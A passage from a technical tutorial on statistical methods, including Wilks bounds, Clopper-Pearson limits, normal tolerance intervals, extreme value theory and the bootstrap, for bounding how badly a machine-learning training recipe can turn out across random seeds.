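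The objection is fair, but it concerns the bound's precision, and the bound is still valid. The problem is also worst for long-tailed distributions, and a robustness score can't fall below zero. But recipes that occasionally collapse have a similar problem. Suppose a recipe collapses to 0.50 in 2% of runs and otherwise scores about 0.80. The worst of 59 runs will then be 0.50 about 70% of the time and about 0.80 the other 30%. Both are correct lower bounds on the 5%-quantile, which is about 0.80, but they would give readers very different impressions of the recipe.

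Realistic simulations show the same variation. Lee, Chung and colleagues (2014) simulated a loss-of-coolant accident 3,500 times, which took a cluster of 14 PCs two weeks. They found that the limit based on the most extreme result varied by as much as the uncertainty it was supposed to describe.

Hessling (2016), in *Sampling Variance and Bias of the Wilks Conservative Estimate of Confidence Intervals*, goes further, arguing that the relative sampling uncertainty of a bound can reach 100% and that up to 10% of bounds may fail where users expect 5%. The 10% figure is less relevant to training runs. Hessling distinguishes using the formula for uncertainty in models from using it for repeated sampling in experiments, the problem Wilks addressed. Retraining with fresh seeds is repeated sampling, so the 5% failure rate follows directly from the derivation above.

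### Using the second-worst run or a later one

A steadier bound comes from making more runs and reporting a less extreme one. The second-worst run lies above q only if at most one run has landed at or below q. That can happen in two ways. Either all n runs are above q, or exactly one is not, and any of the n runs could be that one. The chance of error is therefore

(1 − p)ⁿ + n p (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹

With p = 0.05, this probability first drops below 5% at n = 93, so a 95/95 bound from the second-worst run takes 93 runs, 34 more than a bound from the worst run.

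For the r-th worst run, the chance of error is the probability that fewer than r runs land at or below q:

Σ C(n, j) pʲ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed over j from 0 to r − 1

Here C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j runs out of n. Pál and Makai's 2002 paper derives the formula in a way that shows why it doesn't depend on the shape of the score distribution. The derivation replaces each score with the fraction of all possible runs that score below it. For any continuous distribution, these fractions are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, so the fraction below the r-th worst of n runs always follows a beta distribution with parameters r and n − r + 1.

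Hallee and Metzroth (2017), in *Evaluation of Wilks’ One-sided Non-parametric Formula Against Analytical Parametric Methods*, measured how much caution each choice adds when results are normally distributed. They worked with upper limits, but a normal distribution is symmetric, so their figures apply to the low tail too. The 5% quantile of a normal distribution is 1.645 SDs below the mean.

| Run that serves as the 95/95 bound | Runs needed | Average position, in SDs below the mean | Excess over 1.645 |
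|---|---|---|---|
| Worst | 59 | 2.31 | 41% |
| Second-worst | 93 | 2.12 | 29% |
| Third-worst | 124 | 2.03 | 24% |
| Fourth-worst | 153 | 1.99 | 21% |
| Fifth-worst | 181 | 1.95 | 19% |

If a recipe's scores were normal with a mean of 0.80 and an SD of 0.05, the true 5%-quantile would be 0.718. The worst of 59 runs would average 0.684, and the fourth-worst of 153 would average 0.701. Moving from the worst run to the second-worst tightens the bound most, and each further step tightens it less.

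Hallee and Metzroth of Idaho National Laboratory recommended 153 runs for the lab's new reactor-analysis program. The program it was to replace assumed normally distributed results and needed 1,200 runs to reduce the error to about 3%. They accepted a 21% overshoot in exchange for fewer runs. Lee and colleagues likewise advise going beyond the second most extreme result. A team fine-tuning a small model might follow this advice, but a team with a large model may have trouble doing even 59 runs.

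### Counting failures against a fixed bar

Often the lowest acceptable score is already set, and we want to know how often a run will fall below it. Each run then either passes or fails, and only the number of failures in n runs, k, matters. If each run fails with probability b, then k has a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in n tosses of a biased coin.

The exact upper limit goes back to Clopper and Pearson in 1934. It is the largest failure probability at which k or fewer failures would still have a probability of at least δ. For k below n, it is the value of b that solves

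Σ C(n, j) bʲ (1 − b)ⁿ⁻ʲ = δ, summed over j from 0 to k

When there are no failures, only (1 − b)ⁿ remains on the left, so b = 1 − δ^(1/n). This formula gave the 45% for five runs. When three of 59 runs fail, the observed rate is 5.1%, but the upper limit is 11.0% at 90% confidence and 12.6% at 95% confidence.

Pál and Makai recommend this kind of count, which they call the *sign test*, as the remedy for the unstable maximum. The engineer counts the results on the safe side of the legal limit and computes a confidence limit for the probability of landing there. An extreme result counts as only one failure, so it can't change the answer much. But the count doesn't distinguish a run that missed the threshold by one point from one that missed it by forty.

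For more than 50 runs, they switch to a normal approximation, which is risky when failures are few. Their table lists 108 safe results out of 110 as sufficient for a 95/95 claim. By the exact sum, a system with a true failure rate of 5% would do at least that well 8% of the time, more than the 5% that the claim permits. With two failures, the exact calculation requires 124 runs for a 95/95 claim.

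Counting failures and ranking runs are two forms of the same calculation, which is why both give 124. A recipe passes a 95/95 test with no failures in 59 runs, at most one in 93, at most two in 124 or at most three in 153. Good recipes are more likely to pass the longer tests. A recipe that truly fails in 1% of runs will pass the 59-run test only 55% of the time, because a single failure means failing the test. It will pass the longer tests 76%, 87% and 93% of the time.

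The answer depends heavily on where the bar is. Choi and colleagues ran two recipes 59 times each and applied four bars to the same scores. The scores are balanced accuracies, so guessing would give 0.50. The limits in the table are at 90% confidence.

| Bar | DeBERTa-v3-base: failures in 59 runs | Upper limit | RoBERTa-base: failures in 59 runs | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 3.8% | 0 | 3.8% |
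| 0.55 | 1 | 6.4% | 24 | 49.9% |
| 0.60 | 2 | 8.8% | 30 | 59.9% |
| 0.70 | 3 | 11.0% | 46 | 84.9% |

The two recipes look equally safe at a bar of 0.50, but only because a model that guesses can clear that bar. A low failure probability can't be interpreted without knowing the bar.

### Tolerance intervals and recipe cards in machine learning

Patterson and colleagues recommend distribution-free tolerance intervals to reinforcement-learning researchers, who usually report a confidence interval for the mean. As the number of runs grows, that interval shrinks toward zero width, even if some runs are disastrous, while a tolerance interval approaches the actual range that holds the stated share of runs.

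Their example uses 50 runs of DQN on Mountain Car, a simulated task in which a weak car has to climb a hill. They sort the scores, use the binomial distribution to find how many runs they can leave outside the interval, and divide these between the top and the bottom. A two-sided interval that covers 90% of runs with 95% confidence takes at least 46 runs. Because 50 is barely above that minimum, the exact interval extends from the worst run to the best. Someone who cares only about bad runs needs just a lower bound, which takes at least 29 runs.

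Choi and colleagues apply failure counting to published fine-tuning recipes. Developers usually describe a released model in a document called a *model card*. In October 2026, Choi and colleagues examined the cards of 300 fine-tuned language models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Only three cards included results from more than one training run, and none gave the rate at which training fails. They therefore propose a *recipe card*, an addendum that gives how often runs of the recipe fail to meet a chosen threshold.

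Before any run, the author of a recipe card writes down the recipe, the test data and the bar. The author also fixes the number of runs, the error level δ and the highest acceptable failure probability ε, and records who chose these three values. Every run gets a fresh seed and counts toward the total, even if the author would normally throw it away. Nobody may use the test data to select runs or to decide when to stop training, because that would inflate the scores. The author then counts the failures and computes the Clopper-Pearson limit. If the limit is at or below ε, the claim is "established". Otherwise it is "not established", which means only that the evidence is insufficient.

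If no run fails, Wilks's formula, with ε in place of p, gives the smallest number of runs that can establish a claim. That number is 22 when ε and δ are both 10%, 59 when both are 5% and 459 when both are 1%. Choi and colleagues recommend 22 or 59 runs for most uses, and 459 for uses such as screening clinical text. They calculate the total cost as n times the cost of one run. A claim covers only the recipe that produced the runs, so new training data require a new card.

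These minimums assume that no run fails, but even an acceptable recipe will sometimes have a failed run. The table gives the probability that a recipe receives an "established" verdict when ε and δ are both 10%.

| Runs | Failures permitted | True failure rate 1% | 3% | 5% | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 0 | 80% | 51% | 32% | 10% | 1% |
| 59 | 2 | 98% | 74% | 43% | 6% | 0% |

At both sample sizes, a recipe that fails one time in five almost never passes. But a recipe with a 5% failure rate, half the maximum the user would accept, is rejected more often than not, even with 59 runs. To give an acceptable recipe at least an 80% chance of approval, 22 runs are enough if its true failure rate is 1%, but it takes 65 runs at 3% and 128 at 5%. The exact formula allows three failures in 65 runs and eight in 128. Choi and colleagues point out that any rule with the same error level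 would need about as many runs, since recipes with failure rates of 5% and 10% both produce only a few failures in 59 runs.

The protocol settles everything beforehand because a publisher who fears such a result will be tempted to adjust the test along the way. Suppose a recipe fails slightly more than 10% of the time, and the publisher makes 22 runs, starting over with 22 new ones whenever a set contains a failure. Each set has nearly a 10% chance of containing no failures, so the chance of a false approval is about 19% within two sets and about 40% within five.

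The publisher may add runs after the first verdict if it plans for them. The chance that at least one verdict is wrong is at most the sum of the verdicts' separate chances of error, so the publisher divides δ between them before the first run. Splitting δ = 10% evenly over two verdicts gives each an error level of 5%. The first verdict then needs 29 clean runs instead of 22. The second card must also report the result of the first.

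A publisher whose worst run scores 0.66 against a bar of 0.70 could lower the bar to 0.66 after seeing the results and report no failures. On its own, the new statement would be a correct tolerance bound, because Wilks's argument holds wherever the worst run lands. But users needed a score of at least 0.70, and they can't learn from the new statement how often they will get it.

### Runs too rare to appear in the sample

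A 95/95 bound does not limit how badly the remaining 5% of runs can do. If a recipe collapses in 1% of runs, there is a 55% chance that 59 runs contain no collapse. The worst of the 59 may then score 0.80, and the claim that at least 95% of runs score 0.80 or more will be true even though one run in a hundred is useless. Detecting such a collapse with 95% confidence takes 299 runs, and if the first 59 contain no collapse, they give no sign that the other 240 are needed.

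A study of simulated hardware gives an idea of how far the worst of a random sample can be from the worst possible case. In *Targeted Search Shows That Random-Device Testing Underestimates Worst-Case Error*, Roy, Yoo and colleagues (2026) simulated optical processors that carry out part of a neural network's calculation. Each device has four of these processors, and each processor has eight properties, such as the alignment of its lenses, that may vary within set tolerances. For each of 120 trained models, the researchers compared 1,000 randomly drawn devices with one found by searching for the largest error.

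In all 120 cases, the search found a device within tolerance whose error was 1.06 to 2.71 times the largest error among the 1,000 random devices. For four of the models, the worst of 100,000 random devices reached only 47% to 68% of the error the search found. In 39 models of a heat exchanger, the search exceeded the worst of 1,000 random devices, and therefore the worst of 59, on both quantities that engineers would monitor.

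None of the 1,000 random devices reached the error found by search, so the Clopper-Pearson limit puts the share of such devices at no more than 0.37% for each model. Random testing correctly showed that these devices are rare, but they are also much worse than the rest, and a count of failures does not measure how bad they are.

The comparison with training runs is only an analogy. The search worked because a small change in a lens's position produces a small change in the error, so an algorithm can move step by step toward worse devices. But runs with consecutive seeds, such as 42 and 43, are no more alike than any other two, so searching through seeds for the worst run would just be more random sampling.

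## Reaching the tail from few runs by assuming a shape

Counting needs at least 59 runs for a 95/95 bound because it uses only the order of the scores. But if a recipe's scores follow a normal distribution, the mean and SD determine the whole distribution, including the low tail. Every run helps to estimate the mean and SD, so even an average run gives some information about the worst ones.

Factories have long estimated tails from small samples by assuming a shape. *Normal Tolerance Interval Procedures in the tolerance Package* (Young, 2017) gives the example of a machine that fills one-litre milk containers. Twenty containers held 1.0036 litres on average, and the emptiest held 0.968. Assuming a normal curve, Young's software gives 95% confidence that at least 90% of all containers hold 0.961 litres or more. Without assuming a shape, it would take 29 containers to set any lower limit for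 90% of containers with 95% confidence.

### Why the mean minus two standard deviations is not a safe floor

A common shortcut is to subtract two SDs from the mean and treat the result as a floor. This would be cautious enough if scores were normally distributed and we knew the true mean μ and SD σ, because the 5%-quantile would be at μ − 1.645σ and only 2.3% of runs would score below μ − 2σ.

A few runs give only estimates, x̄ and s, of the true mean and standard deviation. With five runs, the typical error of x̄ is σ/√5, or 0.45σ, and s is more often too low than too high. The shortcut x̄ − 2s ignores both errors. If the scores are normal, its value from five runs lies at or below the true 5%-quantile only 60% of the time. This rises to about 70% with ten runs and 80% with 20, and reaching 95% takes about 67 runs. On average, 7% of new runs score below a floor computed from five runs, three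 times the 2.3% expected if x̄ and s were exact.

### The normal tolerance bound

The remedy is to replace the 2 with a larger number, k, that depends on n. We want x̄ − ks to lie at or below the true quantile with confidence 1 − δ:

Pr(x̄ − ks ≤ μ − zσ) = 1 − δ

Here z is 1.645 for the 5%-quantile. Moving μ to the left and ks to the right, dividing by σ and multiplying by √n turns the condition inside the bracket into

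Z + z√n ≤ k√n · (s/σ), where Z = √n(x̄ − μ)/σ

Z follows a normal curve with mean 0 and SD 1. The ratio s/σ varies independently of Z, in the way that the chi-square distribution describes. Dividing by s/σ gives

(Z + z√n)/(s/σ) ≤ k√n

The left side has the same distribution for every normal curve, so the unknown μ and σ no longer matter. This is the *noncentral t distribution* with n − 1 degrees of freedom and noncentrality z√n. Without the added z√n, it would be the ordinary t distribution. So k is 1/√n times the value that the left side stays below with probability 1 − δ.

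The table gives k for 95% confidence. The values for up to ten runs come from GlobalSpec's *Reliability & Life Testing Handbook, Volume 1*, those for 20 from Young, and those for 50 and 100 from Link's *An Equation for One-Sided Tolerance Limits for Normal Distributions* (1985).

| Runs | k to cover 95% of runs | k to cover 99% of runs |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7.66 | 10.55 |
| 5 | 4.20 | 5.74 |
| 10 | 2.91 | 3.98 |
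| 20 | 2.40 | 3.30 |
| 50 | 2.07 | 2.86 |
| 100 | 1.93 | 2.68 |
| No limit | 1.645 | 2.33 |

Most of the improvement comes from the first runs, as it did for the SD. If the scores are normal, a bound from about 23 runs is on average as close to the true 5% quantile as the worst score from 59 runs. Assuming normality reduces the number of runs needed even more for rarer outcomes, since covering 99% of runs without assuming a shape takes 299 runs.

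The method works well when the spread is small compared with the mean. The 50 copies of ResNet-50 averaged 0.197 on pixelated photos, with an SD of 0.024. Five normally distributed runs with that mean and SD would give a bound of 0.10, and 20 would give 0.14. The true 5%-quantile would be 0.16. Counting could not give a 95/95 bound even with all 50 copies.

Underestimating k is worse than overestimating it, because it makes the estimate of a low quantile too high. Link, a statistician at the US Forest Products Laboratory, gives the example of a factory that checks a low quantile every day and adjusts its machine when the quantile drops. If the estimate is too high, the factory adjusts the machine late. An older formula for k was too low, giving 2.88 for ten observations where the exact value is 2.91. Link's approximation gives 3.00, which is less accurate but safe. Software now computes the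 exact value.

Pooling several similar recipes can lower k. Young gives a version of the bound that uses each recipe's own mean but a single SD estimated from all the recipes. With five runs of each of five recipes, k falls from 4.20 to about 2.7. However, the recipes must share the same true SD, and a handful of runs of each can hardly show whether they do. On pixelated photos, ResNet-50's SD was three times BiT's.

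### What the bound gives for the hundred BERT runs

McCoy and colleagues report the mean, SD and worst score of their 100 fine-tuned BERT models for each kind of sentence on which the lexical-overlap shortcut fails. The next table shows the results of applying the normal-distribution formulas to the four kinds that varied most and to the whole lexical-overlap group. The last column shows what five runs with the same mean and SD would give.

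| Sentences | Mean | SD | Worst of 100 | Normal 5%-quantile | 95/95 bound, 100 runs | 95/95 bound, 5 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole lexical-overlap group | 0.28 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.05 | −0.22 |
| Conjunctions | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.16 | −0.18 |
| Prepositional phrases | 0.41 | 0.18 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.06 | −0.35 |
| Relative clauses | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.06 | −0.26 |
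| Subject and object swapped | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.00 | −0.09 | −0.14 | −0.52 |

For the whole group, the 100-run bound is 0.28 − 1.93 × 0.12, or about 0.05, which is also the worst run's score. The normal assumption gained nothing here, because the second-worst of 100 scores is a 95/95 bound by counting alone, and it is at least 0.05. In two other rows the worst run scored below the bound, as a 95/95 bound allows.

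With five runs, the bound would have been negative in every row, which is correct but useless because accuracy can't be below zero. For the whole group, the bound first rises above zero at about 23 runs. The mean minus two SDs would have been 0.04 with the same five runs, which looks much more sensible only because it leaves out the uncertainty.

A normal curve has the wrong shape for the swapped sentences. With a mean of 0.19 and an SD of 0.17, its 5%-quantile is 0.19 − 1.645 × 0.17, or −0.09, which no model can score. The curve puts 13% of runs below zero. More runs would not help, because they would only bring the bound closer to −0.09. If a score can't be negative, a normal curve gives it an impossible 5%-quantile whenever its SD exceeds about 0.6 times its mean.

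### Transforming a score that has limits

One repair is to convert the scores to a scale without limits, compute the bound there and convert it back. Young's software does this with logarithms for quantities that can't be negative. For an accuracy S between 0 and 1, the usual choice is the *logit*:

logit(S) = ln(S/(1 − S))

The logit turns a score of 0.5 into 0 and stretches the regions near 0 and 1 to minus and plus infinity. A higher score always has a higher logit, so the 5% quantile of the logits is the logit of the 5% quantile of the scores, and a 95/95 bound on the logits is still a 95/95 bound when converted back to scores.

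Suppose five runs score 0.15, 0.20, 0.26, 0.34 and 0.45. Their mean is 0.28 and their SD is 0.12, so the ordinary bound is −0.22, as in the first row of the table. The logits of these scores have a mean of −1.01 and an SD of 0.60. On the logit scale, the bound is −1.01 − 4.20 × 0.60 = −3.53, which converts back to a score of 0.03. Unlike −0.22, this is a possible score, but it is still too low to be very reassuring.

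The logit of a score of 0 is minus infinity, and at least one of the BERT runs scored 0 by getting every swapped sentence wrong. Analysts usually replace the 0 with a small positive number, but the result depends on which number they choose, and the data don't determine the choice. In a hypothetical set of 20 runs, 19 have logits with a mean of −1 and an SD of 0.6, and the last run scores 0. Entering that score as 0.01 gives a 95/95 bound of 0.028, while entering it as 0.0005, which is half a correct answer out of a thousand, gives 0.006.

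If many runs score exactly 0, no choice of number will help, because a smooth curve can't represent many identical scores. A transformation only changes which values have to be normal, from the scores to their logits. Someone who tries several transformations and keeps the one with the highest bound can no longer claim 95% confidence.

### Extreme value theory

A normal bound estimates the tail from the middle of the distribution, where most runs lie. Extreme value theory instead uses only the most extreme observations. Hydrologists use it to estimate floods larger than any on record. The theory rests on a result similar to the central limit theorem. For most smooth distributions, the far tail takes one of a few standard shapes, whatever the middle looks like.

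In the *block maxima* method, the analyst splits the observations into equal blocks, keeps the most extreme value from each, and fits the generalized extreme value distribution, which has three parameters, to those values. For robustness scores, the analyst keeps the lowest score in each block instead of the maximum. The method is wasteful when runs are expensive, because a hundred runs in blocks of ten leave only ten values for estimating the three parameters.

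The second method keeps every run below a low threshold u. If y is the distance by which a run falls short of u, then for a low enough threshold the shortfalls approximately follow the *generalized Pareto distribution*:

Pr(shortfall > y) = (1 + ξy/β)^(−1/ξ)

The scale β sets the typical size of a shortfall, and the shape ξ determines how quickly large ones become rare. When ξ is negative, the tail ends at a definite lowest score. When it is zero, the formula becomes e^(−y/β), and when it is positive, large shortfalls are more common still. If a fraction ζ of runs fall below u, then for any p smaller than ζ the p-quantile is

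u − (β/ξ)[(p/ζ)^(−ξ) − 1]

The formula gives quantiles far below the worst observed run, which counting cannot do. But these quantiles depend heavily on ξ, which is hard to estimate. With N runs below the threshold, the usual estimate of ξ has a standard error of about (1 + ξ)/√N when N is large.

With a threshold of 0.70, 10% of runs below it, β = 0.05 and ξ = 0, the 0.1%-quantile is 0.47. Getting 25 runs below the threshold takes about 250 runs in all, and the standard error of ξ is then 0.2. An error of that size moves the estimated quantile to 0.55 or 0.32, depending on its direction. With 1,000 runs, 100 of them below the threshold, the same calculation gives a range of 0.41 to 0.52. Few people will retrain a model that often, and those who can don't need the theory for the 5%-quantile or the 1%-quantile, because 299 runs are enough to estimate both by counting. The theory becomes worthwhile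 at about the 0.1%-quantile, where counting takes 2,995 runs.

Even with hundreds of runs, extrapolating the tail can miss a separate group of failures. Suppose that 99% of a recipe's runs follow a normal curve with mean 0.80 and SD 0.03, while 1% collapse to 0.50 for an unrelated reason. A hundred runs will contain no collapse 37% of the time. The lowest ten will then lie between roughly 0.72 and 0.76 and look like an ordinary smooth tail. Extending that tail puts the 0.1%-quantile at about 0.71, but the true value is 0.50. The fit would still look good, because the ordinary runs do have that tail.

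The mathematics holds only below a sufficiently low threshold, which for this recipe must be low enough to exclude the ordinary runs. Collecting 25 collapsed runs would take about 2,500 runs in total. The normal bound can also miss low scores that are absent from the sample. When five runs of the earlier recipe B all score 0.82, s is zero and the bound is 0.82 for any k, although one run in ten scores 0.62.

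### Limits that hold for any shape

Chebyshev's inequality, from 1867, uses the mean and SD without assuming a shape. For any distribution with mean μ and SD σ, the chance that a score lies λ or more SDs from the mean is at most 1/λ². This bound falls to 5% only at λ = 4.47, so the range it gives is wide even when μ and σ are known. When they are unknown, people often substitute estimates, but Stellato, Van Parys and Goulart (2015) warn in *Multivariate Chebyshev Inequality with Estimated Mean and Variance* that this can give unreliable results.

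Saw, Yang and Mo found a version in 1984 that is valid for the estimates themselves. For a new run with score S,

Pr(|S − x̄| ≥ λs) ≤ (1/(n + 1)) · ⌊(n + 1)(n² − 1 + nλ²)/(n²λ²)⌋

where the brackets ⌊ ⌋ mean rounding down to a whole number.

To prove the formula, we add the new run to the n old ones and measure how many joint SDs each of the n + 1 scores lies from their joint mean, dividing by n + 1 rather than n when computing the SD. The squares of these distances average exactly 1, so at most (n + 1)/c² runs can lie c or more SDs from the mean. We can round this bound down because the number of runs is whole. Since all the runs come from the same recipe, the new one is equally likely to be any of the n + 1, so its chance of lying that far away is at most the rounded bound divided by n + 1. Rewriting the joint mean and SD in terms of x̄ and s gives the formula.

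However large λ is, the expression inside the brackets stays above (n + 1)/n, and therefore above 1. Rounding it down gives at least 1, so the limit is never below 1/(n + 1). For five runs, the limit is 17% at three SDs below the mean and stays at 17% any further out. Reaching 5% takes at least 19 runs. Like the 1/6 chance that a sixth run is the worst so far, this percentage is an average over sets of runs, so it is a weaker guarantee than a 95/95 bound.

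The inequality's bound reaches its lowest value once λ exceeds (n + 1)/√n. This is of little use to anyone who has the individual scores, because none of n runs can lie more than (n − 1)/√n SDs from their own mean, so the cutoff is already beyond the worst run.

| Runs | Lowest possible limit, 1/(n + 1) | SDs from the mean needed to reach it | Farthest that any of the n runs can lie from their mean, in SDs |
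|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 17% | 2.68 | 1.79 |
| 10 | 9% | 3.48 | 2.85 |
| 19 | 5% | 4.59 | 4.13 |
| 59 | 1.7% | 7.81 | 7.55 |
| 99 | 1% | 10.05 | 9.85 |

The floor from the inequality is thus always lower than the worst run's score. Using the worst score as the floor gives the same guarantee, since a new run also has at most a 1/(n + 1) chance of scoring below it. The inequality's floor is lower partly because the inequality also covers unusually high scores, which do no harm here.

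Stellato and colleagues extend the result to several scores per run, such as accuracies on different test sets. Before rounding and the cap at 100%, the limit grows in proportion to the number of scores. With five runs and two test sets, it can't go below 33%. They suggest that assuming the scores have a single peak might lower the limits, though scores from recipes that sometimes collapse have two peaks.

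The inequality is most useful to readers who have only a published mean and SD, but it may tell them little. For the lexical-overlap group, whose mean and SD come from 100 runs, the floor must be 4.5 SDs below the mean, at −0.26, to keep the chance of a run falling below it to at most 5%.

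## Resampling the runs: what the bootstrap can and cannot estimate

The bootstrap, which the statistician Bradley Efron introduced in *Bootstrap Methods* (1979), treats the observed scores as if they were the recipe's whole distribution. It assumes no particular shape for the distribution of scores and needs no formula for the quantity of interest.

### The method on five scores

For n runs, the procedure has four steps.

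1. Draw n scores at random from the n observed ones, putting each back before the next draw. Some runs will appear twice or more in this *resample* and others not at all.
2. Compute the statistic of interest, such as the mean, from the resample.
3. Repeat both steps thousands of times.
4. Take the standard deviation of the results as the statistic's standard error, and the middle 95% of them as a 95% interval, called the *percentile interval*.

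Suppose five runs score 0.15, 0.20, 0.26, 0.34 and 0.45, as in the logit example. Three possible resamples are:

| Resample | Mean | SD | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15, 0.15, 0.26, 0.34, 0.34 | 0.248 | 0.095 | 0.15 |
| 0.20, 0.20, 0.26, 0.45, 0.45 | 0.312 | 0.128 | 0.20 |
| 0.15, 0.20, 0.20, 0.20, 0.26 | 0.202 | 0.039 | 0.15 |

Hesterberg (2014), in *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap*, recommends 10,000 resamples for routine use. With five scores there are only 5⁵ = 3,125 equally likely sequences of draws, so we can use them all to compute the bootstrap distribution exactly. The last column of the table below gives the standard intervals for normally distributed scores: the *t interval*, x̄ ± 2.78 s/√5, for the mean and the chi-square interval for the SD.

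| Statistic | Observed | Bootstrap 95% interval | Interval assuming a normal curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.28 | 0.19 to 0.38 | 0.13 to 0.43 |
| SD | 0.12 | 0.04 to 0.15 | 0.07 to 0.34 |
| Minimum | 0.15 | 0.15 to 0.26 | |

The bootstrap intervals are narrower mostly because of an error. Larger samples reduce this error for the mean and the SD but do not remove it for the minimum.

### Unusual statistics and many tasks at once

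The same four steps work for almost any statistic, including many that have no convenient formula. Hesterberg describes how Google estimates the increase in brand awareness from an advertisement, using two chained regression models to correct for who saw the advertisement and who answered the survey. A formula for the estimate's standard error would be hard to derive and would need updating whenever the model changed, so Google bootstraps it. A robustness researcher could also bootstrap the ratio of the spread on shifted data to the spread on ordinary data, as long as each draw takes a whole run with both of its scores.

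The bootstrap can also pool many tasks, which is its main use in reinforcement learning. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) established the current practice in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*. They found that researchers often reported a single number with no interval, despite having only a few runs per task. More runs were often impractical, since five runs on each of the 50 or more games in a standard Atari benchmark took over 1,000 GPU-days. They therefore recommend a *stratified* bootstrap, which resamples the runs of each game separately, computes one overall score from all the games, and repeats the process.

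Researchers tested bootstrap intervals by training one algorithm 200 times on each of 26 Atari games and treating the result from all 200 runs as the truth. They then drew 10,000 smaller sets of runs and counted how often their 95% intervals contained that result. For the mean on a single game, it took at least 20 to 30 runs for this rate to come close to 95%, and for many games it was still too low at 30. For scores pooled over all 26 games, 5 to 10 runs per game were enough, but three were too few.

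Pooling helps because a lucky set of runs on one game tends to offset an unlucky set on another. But the resulting interval is for an average over games, which is of little use for judging how badly one recipe can turn out. The summary score that Agarwal and colleagues favor, the *interquartile mean*, discards the lowest and highest quarters of all runs before averaging, which makes it stable but also removes the low tail. They suggest other summaries for the tail, such as the average of the lowest quarter, or a curve that gives the share of runs above each score.

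### Resampling seeds and test examples together

A recipe's average score is uncertain because the runs and the test examples are both limited in number. Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, trained 25 copies of BERT from scratch with different seeds and devised the *Multi-Bootstrap* to account for both sources of uncertainty. The method starts from a table of predictions with one row per test example and one column per seed.

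1. Draw as many seeds as there are columns, with replacement.
2. Draw as many test examples as there are rows, with replacement.
3. Score each drawn seed on the drawn examples.
4. Average these scores over the drawn seeds.
5. Repeat, for example 1,000 times, and use the spread of the averages as the uncertainty.

Every seed in a resample is scored on the same examples. Models from one recipe tend to do badly on the same examples, so a sample with many hard ones lowers all their scores together. If each pretrained model has several fine-tuning runs, the procedure averages over those first and resamples only the pretraining seeds.

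Resampling only the seeds or only the test items can make a result look more certain than it is. Sellam and colleagues compared two ways of reducing gender bias in BERT, using 25 models for each and sentences about 60 occupations. The p-value for the difference was 0.132 when they resampled both seeds and occupations, 0.053 when they resampled only occupations, and 0.005 when they resampled only seeds.

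Their proof that the method works applies as the numbers of seeds and examples both become large. It also concerns the average over seeds, so it does not justify using the method to estimate the worst seed or a low quantile.

### Why intervals from a handful of runs are too narrow

Bootstrapping five scores is limited mainly because the scores only approximate the recipe's distribution and are, on average, less spread out. A smaller problem is that five different scores can form only 126 distinct resamples, because the order of the draws doesn't matter.

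The bootstrap treats the observed mean as the true mean, so the variance of the distribution it draws from is the sum of squared deviations divided by n rather than n − 1. This makes the SD too small by a factor of √((n − 1)/n), which is 0.89 for five runs. In the example, the SD is 0.106 instead of 0.119. The standard error of the mean shrinks by the same factor.

The percentile interval also makes no allowance for the error in the SD itself. For normally distributed scores it extends about 1.96 standard errors to each side, where the t interval for five runs extends 2.78. The ratio is 0.71, and multiplying it by 0.89 gives 0.63, so the bootstrap interval is only about 63% as wide as it should be. In the example, the widths are 0.186 and 0.294, which is the same ratio. Hesterberg's figures for normally distributed scores show how quickly the problem fades:

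| Runs | Width compared with the t interval | How often the "95%" interval misses the true mean |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 63% | 15% |
| 10 | 82% | 10% |
| 20 | 91% | 7% |
| 40 | 96% | 6% |
| 80 | 98% | 6% |

Hesterberg argues that the classical formulas are better suited to small samples and the bootstrap to large ones, the reverse of what many people think. Even for the exponential distribution, which is strongly skewed, the t interval is more accurate than the bootstrap percentile interval for up to 34 observations. The percentile interval needs 2,383 observations before its error rate on each side is within 10% of the intended 2.5%.

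A simple correction is to use a wider range of the resampled means. With five runs, Hesterberg's *expanded* percentile interval leaves out 0.1% of them at each end instead of 2.5%. In the example, it runs from 0.16 to 0.43, close to the t interval. Its coverage with five runs is much better than the ordinary percentile interval's, but still poor. The *bootstrap t* instead divides each resampled mean's error by that resample's own standard error. For exponentially distributed data, it needs 101 observations to be as accurate as the percentile interval is with 2,383.

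Pooling only partly corrects intervals that are too narrow. Hesterberg gives the example of a survey of welfare cheating that the British Department of Work and Pensions wanted to bootstrap. The survey had two people in each of its many groups, so the bootstrap standard error would have been too small by a factor of √(1/2), however many groups there were. Similarly, with three runs per game, the standard error is too small by a factor of √(2/3), and a nominal 95% interval for the average over many games contains the true value about 89% of the time. Coverage is 92% with five runs per game and 94% with ten. These rates fit the results from Atari.

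The narrowness is worse for the SD. The most spread-out resample of five scores contains only the best and worst runs, three copies of one and two of the other, and its SD is 0.55 times the observed range. In the example that is 0.164, so no bootstrap interval taken from these resamples can reach higher, although the chi-square interval extends to 0.34. If scores are normally distributed, even the most spread-out resample has a smaller SD than the recipe in 30% of all sets of five runs, so a "95%" percentile interval misses the recipe's true SD at least 30% of the time.

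### Why the bootstrap fails for the worst run

A bootstrap resample of five runs cannot contain a score lower than the worst of those five, although a second set of five training runs would include a lower score half the time.

The bootstrap also returns the observed minimum far too often. A single draw misses the worst run with probability 1 − 1/n, so all n draws miss it with probability (1 − 1/n)ⁿ. The chance that the resampled minimum equals the observed one is therefore

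1 − (1 − 1/n)ⁿ

When five runs are resampled with replacement, the chance that a resample includes the lowest run is 67%. In the example, the resampled minimum is therefore 0.15 in 67% of resamples, 0.20 in 25%, 0.26 in 7% and higher in the other 1%.

When the bootstrap resamples 59 runs, there is a 64% chance that the lowest score in the resample is the lowest score in the original sample. More runs hardly help, because this chance approaches 1 − 1/e, or 63%, as the number of runs grows. *When the bootstrap doesn’t work* (2017) adds that the second-lowest score has about a 23% chance of being the resampled minimum, and that the chances for higher scores fall off geometrically. The resampled minimum therefore almost always takes one of a few values, however large the sample is, whereas the worst score in a new set of runs varies smoothly if the scores themselves do.

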